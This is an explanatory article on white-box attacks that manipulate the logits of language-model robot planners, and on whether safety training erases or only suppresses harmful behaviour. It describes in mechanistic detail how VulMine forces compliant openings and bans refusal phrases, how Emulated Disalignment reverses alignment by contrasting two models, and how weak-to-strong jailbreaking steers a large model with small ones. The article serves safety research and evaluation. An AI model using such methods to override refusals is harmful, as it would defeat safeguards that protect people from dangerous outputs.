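# White-box attacks on robot planners through logits, and whether safety alignment erases harmful behaviour or only suppresses it

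## What is a language-model robot planner, and what does white-box access change?

A language-model robot planner turns an instruction and a description of the scene into a sequence of actions for a robot. Research teams use such planners on household robots, two-armed machines and humanoids. Most of the underlying models have been trained to refuse harmful requests. Someone with white-box access, which means access to the model's internals, can alter its logits, the scores it uses to choose each word, and so obtain plans it would normally refuse. These attacks raise the question of whether safety training removes a model's capacity for harmful plans or only makes those plans rare.

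### From a spoken request to a moving arm

*Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (Fumoto, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. The robot, a Toyota Human Support Robot, has a wheeled base and one arm with a gripper. In the paper's example, the spoken request is "Bring me the cup on the desk." A speech recognition model called Whisper converts the sound into text. Software then assembles a prompt, the text that goes into the language model, from a description of the robot's role, information about the environment, the command and a list of 12 available skills with names such as *move*, *find_obj* and *grasp*. The language model picks skills from the list and puts them in order: go to the desk, find the cup, grasp it.

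Each skill hides a good deal of machinery. *Find_obj* runs an object detector on the camera image, and *grasp* estimates where to take hold of the cup from a cloud of 3D points. Further down, something has to drive the joints. Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025), in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, hand each action to a motion planner, a conventional algorithm that computes a path for the arm and rejects paths on which it would hit something. Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct2Act*, describe the last step. Their controller repeatedly measures the gap between gripper and object and computes a velocity from the size of that gap and how fast it is changing, until the gripper is close enough to hold still. (Their instruction parser is a small network and not a large language model, but the lower half of the system could serve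 either.)

The planner outputs text, which moves nothing until other software reads it. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a script extracts the actions from the reply, and a reply that the script cannot parse counts as a failure. For an attack to work, the harmful plan must also be executable, meaning that the robot can carry it out in its actual surroundings. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security threats, reports that tricks which work on chatbots often fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that do not exist. The collision check tests only geometry, so a path that serves a bad purpose can still pass it.

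Planners also tend to run many times within one task. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes a grasping skill that reports success while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The planner receives the image and outputs a new plan to view the cup from another side and try a different grasp. Anyone who controls the planner's scores can influence each of these calls, including the ones that correct earlier mistakes.

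A planner is easy to confuse with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Many robots contain both. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, write the combination as two probability distributions:

- planner: π(*l* | *o*, *I*), which gives a short instruction *l* from the observations *o* and the overall task *I*;
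- VLA: π(*a* | *o*, *l*), which gives a movement *a* from the current observation and that short instruction.

The robot holds *l* fixed while the VLA produces a series of movements, and then control returns to the planner. If a timer triggers the handover, Hu and colleagues recommend an interval of around 4 to 8 seconds. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) illustrates the division with a request to pack a suitcase for London. The planner checks the itinerary and a weather forecast, then tells the VLA to pack the rain jacket, and the VLA turns this instruction into arm movements.

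The boundary between planner and VLA is not always clear. The VLA in that system can also generate short notes, such as an instruction to close the gripper, before the robot moves, and some planners skip the VLA and send movement targets straight to the body's controller. The distinction still matters because an attack that extracts a harmful list of steps from a planner is not yet evidence about a VLA, which outputs movements and is trained differently.

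### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the cup robot's planner is about to produce its first step and, for simplicity, that only three actions are possible, each a single token. The logits are 3 for *move*, 2 for *find_obj* and 0 for *grasp*. Their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 70.5% for *move*, 26.0% for *find_obj* and 3.5% for *grasp*.

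Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding ten to all three logits changes nothing, but raising one action's logit by one point multiplies its odds against each of the others by about 2.7. Adding 3 to the logit of *grasp* alone makes it equal to that of *move*, and both actions then have a probability of 42%. Instead of sampling from these probabilities, Wang and colleagues set their models to take the highest-scoring token every time. Under that setting, adding anything over one point to the logit of *find_obj* would change the robot's first step on every run.

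Real action names usually take several tokens, so the probability of an action is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) introduced an early planner that used such probabilities to rank a fixed list of skills. Under the formula, no finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, so a harmful plan keeps some tiny probability after any amount of training. Every other string of tokens does too, including strings about matters the model never learned, so a nonzero probability alone is little evidence of what a model has retained.

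### How a model comes to refuse

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, by predicting the next token across very large collections of text, some of it harmful. Safety alignment is later training that makes a model refuse or redirect harmful requests. Developers typically begin with supervised examples, which pair harmful requests with the replies they want, such as a short refusal and a reason. They adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that define it) to make each token of those replies more probable. In preference training, which comes next, people or another model compare two replies to the same request, and the developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely and the other kind less likely. If the request is to injure someone with a kitchen robot, both methods raise the logits of words that open a refusal and lower those of words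 that open a plan.

Both methods score the model's output text without specifying what should happen to the harmful prior, which is the tendency or ability to produce harmful output that the model acquired before alignment. Suppression means that the harmful behaviour has become rare, but the prior remains and the behaviour can be restored with little effort. Erasure means that the prior is gone, so restoring the behaviour takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. A model that refuses every request in an ordinary test could be in either condition. Attackers' access to the model's internals is dangerous, but it can also help show which condition the model is in.

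### Levels of access

What an attacker can try depends on which parts of the model are within reach.

| Access | What it allows | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Sending speech, text or images and observing the result | Anyone who can talk to the robot |
| Output probabilities | Reading how probable the model made certain tokens | Customers of a service that returns these figures |
| Logits during generation | Reading and changing the scores before the software picks each token | Whoever controls the software that generates the text |
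| Activations | Reading and changing the intermediate numbers inside the model as it runs | Whoever controls the running model |
| Weights | Copying, retraining or permanently editing the model | Whoever holds the model's files |

These levels are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, but authors draw the lines in different places. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) reserves "white-box" for full access, including the weights and the ability to retrain the model, and counts access to sampling probabilities or activations as "grey-box". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also counts limited access to logits as grey-box. Huang and colleagues define white-box access by what the attacker knows, including the robot's programming interface. A broader definition is more useful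 for attacks on logits, in which white-box access means the ability to read or change a model's weights, activations or logits, as well as send it inputs.

An outsider who can only read output probabilities can estimate how rare a behaviour is without waiting for it to appear in thousands of samples, but cannot make it more common. Someone who can change the logits can make it more common. This change happens while the text is being generated, so it leaves no trace in the model's files, whereas an edit to the weights is present in every copy of the edited model. Anyone who has the weights also has every other kind of access in the table, because running the model means computing its activations, then its logits, then its probabilities.

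### Who the attacker might be

The robot's owner is the obvious candidate for white-box access, but how much access the owner has depends on where the model runs. Fumoto and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4o as their language model, a closed model that runs on its provider's servers, so the team has full control of the robot but cannot access the planner's weights. The laptop on the robot's back has a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, and a model with 2 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 4 GB. The robot could therefore run a small planner locally, which would give its owner every level of access in the table.

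A supplier can alter a published model before passing it on to a buyer, either inside a robot or as a download. Huang and colleagues describe studies in which researchers retrained a planner so that a particular harmless-looking command, or something in the surroundings, triggered a malicious sequence of actions. A supplier could also leave the weights alone and tamper with the software that picks the tokens. A buyer who tests the product only by giving it instructions might not notice either kind of tampering.

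The remaining candidate is an intruder on the robot's computer, which seems the weakest reason to worry about logits in particular. If the model runs in the cloud, breaking into the robot does not expose it. If it runs on board, an intruder with that much control can often command the motors directly, without the planner. The planner would still be useful for working out the steps towards a goal in a room that the intruder has never seen.

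Huang and colleagues call white-box attacks the least practical kind, since they typically presuppose a malicious insider or a full leak of the system. That judgement fits closed models. It fits open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, much less well, because there is nothing left to leak. (A downloaded copy does not give access to somebody else's robot, of course. It does let an attacker rehearse on the same model.)

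A robot builder gives up fairly little capability by choosing an open-weight model. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of the research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. They counted an open model as caught up once the closed model's lead was no longer statistically significant. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies hold back some of their best closed models. On a test of visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly, which is closer to a robot's work, Epoch AI put the lag at about seven months in September 2026.

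A planner may not need the best model. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of Google's Gemini 2.5 as planners and found that size made little difference once the models reasoned step by step before answering, though they suspect that existing robot tasks are too easy to reveal a difference. The chip maker NVIDIA already distributes small models for this purpose: Cosmos Reason 2, which reasons about images of the physical world, comes in sizes of 2 and 8 billion parameters. NVIDIA also says that Reachy 2, an open-source humanoid, will work with NVIDIA's on-board robotics computer, on which developers can run any VLA. Developers who build robots this way routinely have white-box access to their models.

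Some robots rely on closed models, whose weights their owners cannot access. Grid Robotics report that one such model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, outperformed purpose-trained robot models on many benchmarks in an early evaluation, without task-specific training. The owner of a robot that uses it can send prompts and perhaps read some probabilities, but an attacker would need access to OpenAI's systems to change the logits.

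## Where does the claim that alignment only suppresses come from?

The claim appears in a survey of language-driven robots and other embodied agents, posted as a preprint on 2 July 2026. According to a short passage on white-box attacks against planners, hijacking a model's logits reveals that safety alignment merely suppresses harmful priors and does not erase them, which leaves them easy to amplify. The survey supports this with a single example, a tool called VulMine, and includes no experiment of its own.

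The claim therefore depends on the VulMine paper. *Lockpicking LLMs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first described the tool in May 2024 and called it JailMine. A later revision renamed the tool VulMine and changed the paper's title. The paper tests the attack on five open-weight chat models from 2023–24, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. It contains no robot experiment, and none of the five models served as a planner.

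Li and colleagues' claim is also narrower than the survey's version of it. They write that harmful answers remain among a model's possible outputs, at reduced probability. That alone is nearly trivial, because any string of tokens is a possible output. The claim becomes interesting if the harmful answers are easy to bring out, which has to be judged from the experiments.

### How far an agreeable opening gets

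Before building the attack, Li and colleagues ran a preliminary study on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering ten kinds of harm, including fraud, malware and disinformation. They put each request to each model in three forms: the question alone, the question followed by the first words of an agreeable answer ("Sure! Here"), and the question followed by a full opening sentence that restates the request as if the model had accepted it. They collected ten replies to each and used a classifier to label them. The study did not involve changing the logits, so anyone who could type to the models could have run it.

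The table shows these results beside those of the attack itself on the same 100 requests, from the 2024 version of the paper. The first three columns of figures give the share of replies that were harmful. The last two give a different quantity, the share of requests for which an attack succeeded.

| Model | Bare question (replies) | Short opening in the question (replies) | Full opening in the question (replies) | Opening forced in the reply (requests) | Whole attack (requests) |
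|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.00% | 8.20% | 8.95% | 56% | 93% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.00% | 8.40% | 10.85% | 47% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.50% | 58.35% | 76.85% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.80% | 35.15% | 41.55% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma 7B | 9.60% | 14.90% | 18.65% | 69% | 89% |
| Average | 6.38% | 25.00% | 31.37% | 73% | 94% |

Mistral pulls the averages up a good deal. It answered a fifth of the bare questions harmfully, so its training had not made such replies very rare to begin with. Without it, the average for the full opening drops from 31.37% to 20.0%. Both Llama 2 models stayed at about 11% or less whatever the opening. Li and colleagues conclude that longer and more specific openings make harm more likely, but for Llama 2 7B the step from a few words to a whole sentence added only 0.75 percentage points, which could easily be chance. (Several of the percentages cannot come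 from exactly 1,000 replies, so the description of the sample is probably incomplete.)

The opening was in the user's text, so Llama 2 could treat it as part of the question and begin its own reply with a refusal. Its low figures therefore do not prove that its training was thorough.

Li and colleagues looked at the first ten tokens of each refusal and found that over 99% began with one of 17 stock phrases. Most opened with a statement that the model couldn't help or that it was an AI. An attacker who can block a short list of phrases can therefore block most refusals.

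### What the attack does

VulMine puts the agreeable opening in the reply instead of the question. The attacker's software forces the first words, whatever logits the model computed for them. For the next few tokens, it bans words that usually begin a refusal and picks at random from the model's highest-ranked remaining options. The model then writes the rest on its own.

Different random picks produce different candidates, up to 2,000 for each request. A small neural network, trained on replies from the preliminary study, ranks the candidates by how likely they are to lead to harmful text. The software then works through them until an automatic judge accepts a reply as harmful. Nothing in the model's weights changes. (The survey's word "amplify" fits this poorly, since forcing a word overrides the model's preferences, whereas amplification leaves them partly in control.)

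The main result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains output that a judge counts as harmful. On 520 requests from AdvBench, another public collection, the ASR ranged from 90% for Gemma to 98% for Mistral and Llama 3, and averaged 95.65% across the five models. In the 2024 version, an attack took an average of 757 seconds (nearly 13 minutes) per request on one data-centre graphics processor.

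Li and colleagues compared this with three older attacks that work by changing the prompt. GCG, which uses the model's internals to find a near-gibberish string to add to the request, averaged 69% on AdvBench. GPTFuzzer, which mutates prompt templates, averaged 70%. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, averaged 48%. The comparison was uneven, though, because PAIR was allowed roughly 100 attempts per request and GPTFuzzer 500, while VulMine was allowed 2,000. On Mistral, PAIR reached 95% without any access to the model's internals, so changing the logits added almost nothing there.

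The forced opening accounts for much of the attack's success. Used alone on AdvBench, it gave an average attack success rate of 68.52%, reaching 97% on both Mistral and Llama 3. The two Llama 2 models were more resistant, at 38% and 36%, and reached 96% only when the attack also banned refusals.

The 2024 version included no tests against defences. The revised paper adds some and reports an average attack success rate of 72.56% against them, although its abstract quotes the higher figure of "up to 77%". A filter that blocks harmful replies could cause such a drop without changing the model. A lower success rate against defences is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost its harmful priors, and a high rate does not show how much of them it has kept.

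Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The attacker must be able to read and change logits, which restricts the method to open-weight models. Success falls substantially when the attack steers fewer tokens or tries fewer candidates, while raising either number mostly makes the attack slower. They suggest that developers could weaken the attack by training models to refuse in more varied ways, since the ranking network was built around a few patterns.

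### Success somewhere in 2,000 attempts

An ASR of 95.65% is easily misread as the chance that a single attacked reply is harmful. It is the chance of at least one accepted reply among as many as 2,000 candidates. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With *N* = 2,000, a *q* of 0.16% gives about 96%. A model with that rate would also have about a one-in-five chance of producing no harmful replies in a sample of 1,000. So the 0.00% that Llama 2 7B scored in the preliminary study and the 96% it scored under attack could in principle come from the same underlying behaviour, sampled a few times in the first case and very many times in the second.

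That is almost certainly not the whole explanation. The forced opening does change the odds, and attempts on the same request are not independent, because some requests succeed repeatedly and others almost never do. The ranking network also puts promising candidates first, so the attack may often stop long before the 2,000th. Still, the arithmetic shows that the attack should be compared with 2,000 ordinary replies to each bare question, generated with the logits untouched and assessed by the same judge.

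The paper's baseline seems to be much weaker, a single reply to each bare question. On JailbreakBench, the 2024 version lists attack success rates for the bare question of 0%, 0%, 20%, 2% and 10%, which match the shares of harmful single replies in the preliminary study to within a percentage point. If that is where they come from, the jump from 6% to 94% combines the effects of changing the logits and trying many more times. For Mistral, which gave harmful replies to a fifth of bare questions, a few dozen ordinary attempts per question might have raised the success rate considerably.

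This doesn't make the attack less dangerous, because someone with a graphics processor who wants one harmful answer can easily discard 1,999 failures. But the success rate per attempt is better evidence of what safety training leaves inside a model, because it shows how far the model's own tendencies have moved.

### The judge and the backflip

In the 2024 version, a classifier called Llama Guard 2 labels replies as harmful or harmless. Li and colleagues chose it after comparing six classifiers with human judgements, and they report that it very rarely labelled a harmless reply as harmful.

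Even a classifier that very rarely accepts a harmless candidate may do so too often when it reads up to 2,000 candidates and the attack stops at the first one it accepts. Suppose every candidate were harmless and the classifier wrongly accepted one in a thousand. Again assuming independence, it would accept at least one of the 2,000 about 86% of the time. This kind of search will therefore find the classifier's errors as well as harmful outputs from the model.

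The paper's appendix appears to contain one of them. To illustrate VulMine, Li and colleagues print a reply by Llama 2 7B to a request for guidance on physically hurting other people. The reply opens with the forced words, which announce such guidance, but then explains how to do a barrel roll and a backflip by standing with your feet apart, bending your knees and pushing off the ground. Following these instructions wouldn't hurt other people. The forced sentence may be part of the problem, since it puts a declaration of harmful intent at the top of every candidate the judge reads.

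One printed example doesn't show how common such cases are, and it was presumably not chosen for its weakness. Still, the true ASR could be noticeably below 95.65%, most plausibly for Llama 2, where the attack needed the most search. People would need to check a sample of the accepted replies to find out how far below.

The backflip also shows that a forced opening can make a model sound compliant without making it supply anything harmful. The reply contained nothing harmful even though a model of this kind was surely trained on plenty of text about violence.

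### What the experiments say about harmful priors

If a good share of the accepted replies are harmful, as seems likely, any working detail in them must come from the model. The forced opening restates the request and contains no instructions, and the tokens picked after it are ones the model already ranked highly. Li and colleagues obtained these replies in minutes, without retraining the model or showing it worked examples of harmful answers. A model that had never learned the material could not have supplied it after a few forced words. This is real evidence of suppression, which is the part of the survey's claim that holds up best.

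It also fits other research on aligned models. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes a model's behaviour at the first few token positions, which are the ones VulMine overrides.

The experiments do not support the stronger claim that alignment erases nothing. Li and colleagues measured how much effort it takes to restore harmful answers, but not how much it would take to teach them from scratch, so they had no baseline for comparison. They also did not test the same models before alignment, so their results don't show whether the harmful answers came back complete or in vaguer, less accurate versions. The ASR would not reflect this difference, because the judge only classifies replies as harmful or not harmful. Alignment might have erased part of a harmful prior and left enough to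 produce one acceptable candidate in 2,000.

The survey also bases its claim about safety alignment in general on five models, which their developers had trained to refuse using the usual methods of 2023 and 2024. None of those methods was designed to remove knowledge rather than discourage its use. Li and colleagues also go too far when they list model editing, which directly changes what a model has stored, among the defences that only suppress, because their main tests included no edited model.

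### From chat replies to robot plans

The survey itself extends the claim from chatbots to planners. This has some merit, because a planner is usually a language model of the same general kind, and the five models are close in size to those that a robot can run on board. If forced words bring back suppressed text in a chatbot, they could well do so in a planner.

But every request in the VulMine tests asks for text, such as a phishing email, a false news story or a tutorial. This is true even of the requests in JailbreakBench's physical harm category. The AdvBench request closest to robotics asks only for a script to hijack a self-driving car and make it crash. No prompt described a room or objects within reach, or listed skills a robot could use.

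Those differences affect what would count as a successful attack. A sentence announcing the answer could make a plan unreadable to the robot's software, so an attacker would have to force the name of an action instead. The model might then be choosing among a dozen skills that are each harmless on their own, such as going to the kitchen, finding the knife and grasping it. Whether such a plan is harmful depends on its purpose and who is nearby, so a classifier built to recognise dangerous text may not flag it. The survey also argues that fluent plans often fail under physical constraints, which is a good reason not to assume that a success rate from chat applies to robots.

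Speed matters too, because a planner may have to give a new instruction every few seconds, and VulMine needed nearly 13 minutes per request on hardware much more powerful than a typical robot carries. An attacker could prepare a plan in advance, but then the planner couldn't adjust as the room changes. The attacker could instead use the forced opening alone, which takes no longer than an ordinary reply but leaves out the many attempts behind the 95.65%.

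VulMine also starts from a request that is already harmful and stops the model from refusing it. It was never tested on innocent requests, such as fetching a cup. Its relevance to robots therefore depends on how often planners refuse harmful instructions without an attack, because a planner that seldom refuses has little suppression for an attacker to undo.

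## How can changed logits bring back a behaviour that training made rare?

Preference training, in its idealised form, multiplies the probability of each possible output by some factor. Adding a number to a logit also multiplies a probability, so an attacker who controls the logits can reverse much of the training. The attack's success depends on how probable the harmful output was before preference training, so a successful attack can be evidence about that earlier probability. It is good evidence only if the harmful content comes from the attacked model and not from something the attacker added.

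### Why preference training reweights

In a common form of preference training, developers first build a reward model, which gives each reply *y* a score *r*(*y*) for how well it fits people's preferences. They then adjust the language model to earn a high average score. If they pursued the score alone, the ideal result would be a model that only ever produced the single best-scoring reply. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise

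E[*r*(*y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, and E is the average over replies that π generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero only when they are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalises π for moving away from π₀.

This problem has an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use to explain why the penalty works. The divergence is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), so the quantity to maximise is

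Σ π(*y*) [*r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))]

Now define a new distribution,

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for *r*(*y*) and substituting the result into the sum turns the objective into

β log *Z* − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the best possible trained model is π\*. This is the original model with each probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and then rescaled.

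A finite reward, like a finite logit, never reduces an output's probability to exactly zero. To remove an output completely, developers would need an infinitely negative reward, which amounts to a hard ban.

The formula also determines the odds between any two outputs. If two harmful plans receive the same reward, their odds relative to each other do not change. A reward model that penalised every harmful plan equally would therefore make them all rare, but a workable plan would still be as many times more likely than an unworkable one as before. If the reward model penalised detailed plans more heavily than vague ones, a detailed, workable plan would lose some of its advantage over a vague, unworkable one.

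### Where real training departs from the formula

The derivation allows π to be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some distributions, and Korbak and colleagues point out that the ideal one may not be among them. Developers also stop training before it converges. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping early.

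Training can also depart from the formula when one reply is nearly always preferred to the other, as might happen when one is a refusal and the other is a harmful plan. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a popular method that aims at the same ideal distribution but trains directly on pairs of replies, without a reward model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports an argument that DPO overfits to its training pairs when preferences are this one-sided, and effectively ignores the penalty. The harmful reply could then become far rarer than the formula implies for the chosen β.

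Some developers periodically reset the reference model, from which the penalty measures distance, as in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). If each round reached its ideal and used the same rewards, two rounds would square every multiplier. An output with a multiplier of 0.01 would then have one of 0.0001, making it much rarer but still possible.

Leaving out the penalty can do more damage. In experiments with models that handle both images and text, *APO* (2025) found that reasoning improved faster without the penalty at first but later got worse, apparently because the models were forgetting earlier knowledge. This suggests that further training can destroy abilities as well as reweight outputs, although the models lost general skills, not specifically harmful ones.

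Safety training can also shift probability towards harmful replies. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes an attempt to use DPO to make Llama 3 8B refuse unsafe requests more often. The refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because some of the probability taken from one refusal went to harmful replies rather than to other refusals.

Even if training matched the formula exactly, that would determine only the probabilities of outputs, not how the network computes them. A network that works out a harmful plan internally and then blocks it could give the plan the same small probability as one that has lost most of the relevant knowledge and occasionally produces the plan by chance.

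### A planner with three options

Suppose someone gives a kitchen robot a dangerous instruction and its planner has three options, each a single token: refuse, do something safe instead, or take the harmful action. Before training, their probabilities are 10%, 30% and 60%. Training multiplies these by 10, 2 and 0.01, which gives 1.0, 0.6 and 0.006. Dividing each by their sum, 1.606, gives the probabilities after training. The last column shows the probabilities after an attacker adds 6 to the logit of the harmful action.

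| Option | Before training | Multiplier | After training | After adding 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10% | 10 | 62.3% | 24.9% |
| Safe alternative | 30% | 2 | 37.4% | 14.9% |
| Harmful action | 60% | 0.01 | 0.37% | 60.2% |

Adding 6 to a logit multiplies that option's odds by about 403, which raises the frequency of a harmful action from one in 270 attempts to three in five. This does not restore the original model, because refusing is still more likely than the safe alternative, whereas before training it was a third as likely. To recover the original probabilities exactly, the attacker would have to reverse all three of training's multipliers by subtracting 2.3 from the logit for refusing, subtracting 0.7 from the logit for the safe alternative and adding 4.6 to the logit for the harmful action.

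The multipliers are invented, but the resulting refusal rate is realistic. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured the probability that a reply to a harmful request would open with a refusal. Across five models, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 before the models were fine-tuned on harmful examples and from 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards.

### Soft amplification and forcing

Now suppose the harmful action had a probability of one in a billion after training. Adding 6 to its logit would raise that to about one in 2.5 million, and the robot would still almost never choose it. The attacker would have to add about 21 to make it as likely as in the table. The same change therefore has a much smaller effect on the probability of a one-in-a-billion action than on that of an action that training pushed down from 60%.

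This makes soft amplification, a finite increase in some logits, useful for measurement. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to measure with it, using a service that lets customers adjust logits and always returns the top-scoring token. The customer searches for the smallest increase that makes the service return a chosen token. That increase equals the gap between the chosen token's log probability and that of the original top-scoring token. In the table's example, it would be about 5.1. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, and if all were equally likely, a token would need an increase of nearly 12 to reach even odds against all the others combined.

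Forcing a token is equivalent to making its logit infinite. The token then appears every time, whether its probability beforehand was 60% or one in a billion, so its appearance is no evidence of that probability. A very large finite increase has the same problem, because it would also produce almost any token. After a forced opening, such as the one in VulMine, only the text that the model then writes unaided can show what it has retained.

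An attacker can also come close to forcing a whole plan by making a small increase to the right logit at each token. Take a plan of ten tokens, each with a probability of 12.6% given the tokens before it. The whole plan has a probability of about one in a billion. If the attacker knows the plan and adds 6 to the right logit at each step, each token's probability rises to about 98% and the whole plan's to about 84%.

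The source of the logit changes therefore matters as well as their size. A fixed rule, such as lowering the logits of words that open a refusal, contains almost no information about how to do harm, while another language model may contain a great deal. Three attacks on chat models, none of them tested on a robot, illustrate the difference.

### Emulated Disalignment: reversing the training with two models

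An attacker rarely knows the reward that developers used. But if the formula holds, the reward is visible in the difference between the two models, because log π\*(*y*) − log π₀(*y*) equals *r*(*y*)/β minus a constant. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, turn this into an attack. They take the difference between an aligned model and its pretrained version as a measure of safety, and ask what would happen if someone trained the pretrained model to minimise it. The same derivation gives the answer without any training:

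π_attack(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(1+α) / π_aligned(*y*)^α

The number α sets how strongly the attack pushes away from the aligned model. With α = 1, the formula divides each action's original probability by its training multiplier, and the harmful action's probability rises from 60% in the pretrained model to 99.7%. In practice, the software applies the formula to one token at a time, which only approximates applying it to whole replies.

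The attacker needs the complete output probabilities of both models, and the models must share a vocabulary. In practice this means open-weight models whose developers have published both versions. Zhou and colleagues tested four such pairs, with 7 billion parameters per model, on three collections of queries. Half of the queries were harmless. They also instructed the pretrained model to behave maliciously. The table shows the average share of replies that two automatic judges labelled harmful. For the third column of figures, they replaced the aligned model with the same pretrained model under a benign instruction.

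| Family | Aligned model, malicious instruction | Pretrained model, malicious instruction | Pretrained model contrasted with itself | Emulated Disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

The attack makes pretrained models 1.6 to 2.1 times as harmful, so the abstract's claim that it doubles their harmfulness is slightly overstated. The aligned model contributes to the effect, because using it works better than contrasting the pretrained model with itself.

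The aligned model only supplies a signal about which words to avoid. The pretrained model writes the reply, and the attack subtracts the aligned model's word scores. Even if alignment had erased all harmful knowledge, the attack would still work as long as the aligned model gave harmful words low scores. The aligned model doesn't have to be derived from the pretrained one. When Zhou and colleagues paired the pretrained Llama 1 with the aligned Llama 2, the harmful share was 33.5%, marginally higher than with Llama 1's own aligned version.

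Zhou and colleagues also trained a series of models to different levels of safety and found that attacks using the safer ones were generally more harmful. The formula predicts this because stronger safety training leaves a clearer difference to reverse. At the highest safety levels, however, the attack tended to produce short replies with little harmful content. Emulated Disalignment gives developers good reason to reconsider publishing both versions of a model, but it is weak evidence about what remains inside the aligned one.

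### Weak-to-strong jailbreaking: a small model steers a large one

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, keep the aligned model as the one that writes. They use two smaller models to steer it, one aligned and one that they have fine-tuned to answer harmful questions. At each step their software adds the difference between the small models to the large model's log probabilities:

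log *p*_attack = log *p*_large + α (log *p*_small, unsafe − log *p*_small, safe) + constant

Words that are more probable under the unsafe small model than under its safe counterpart become more likely in the large model's output, and words that are equally probable under both keep their usual odds. The attacker must be able to read and change the large model's logits, and all three models need the same vocabulary. The large model runs only once per token and needs no retraining.

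On AdvBench, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 99.2% for the aligned Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and from 1.3% to 99.4% for the version with 13 billion. The rate also exceeded 99% for Vicuna, InternLM and Baichuan2, but these were easier targets, which already complied with between 68% and 92% of the requests without the attack.

However, the small unsafe model reached 96.5% on AdvBench on its own. The attack's success rate therefore shows very little about what the large model retained, since the attacker's own 7-billion-parameter model could already answer most of those requests. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned small model with the ordinary pretrained one, success dropped to 39.8% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 35.7% for the 70-billion-parameter one, so much of the attack's strength came from the harmful fine-tuning.

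The automatic ratings of the replies' harmfulness are more informative. On SALAD-Bench, a more varied collection of requests, the small unsafe model scored 2.29, while the attacked 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models scored 3.11 and 3.32. The large models seem to have added content that the small one lacked. Some of the increase may instead come from the factor α, which exaggerates the difference between the small models. The researchers suspect that α amplifies harm by itself. Applying the same exaggeration to a 7-billion-parameter model would help separate the two effects.

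Zhao and colleagues also note that the attacked models' replies share few exact phrases with those of the small unsafe model. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any two models answering the same question independently will often choose different words.

The way the steering fades gives better evidence about suppression. Zhao and colleagues gave the safe and unsafe models the same partial replies to harmful questions and compared their predictions for the next token. The predictions differed most at the start and grew more alike as the reply got longer. The small models' combined influence should therefore shrink too, leaving the large model to write most of the later text with little help. In this way, the attack resembles a forced opening in which another model chooses the words. The later text matters because a 70-billion-parameter model that had lost the relevant knowledge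 would have had little to add there, though the small model could have filled some of the gap.

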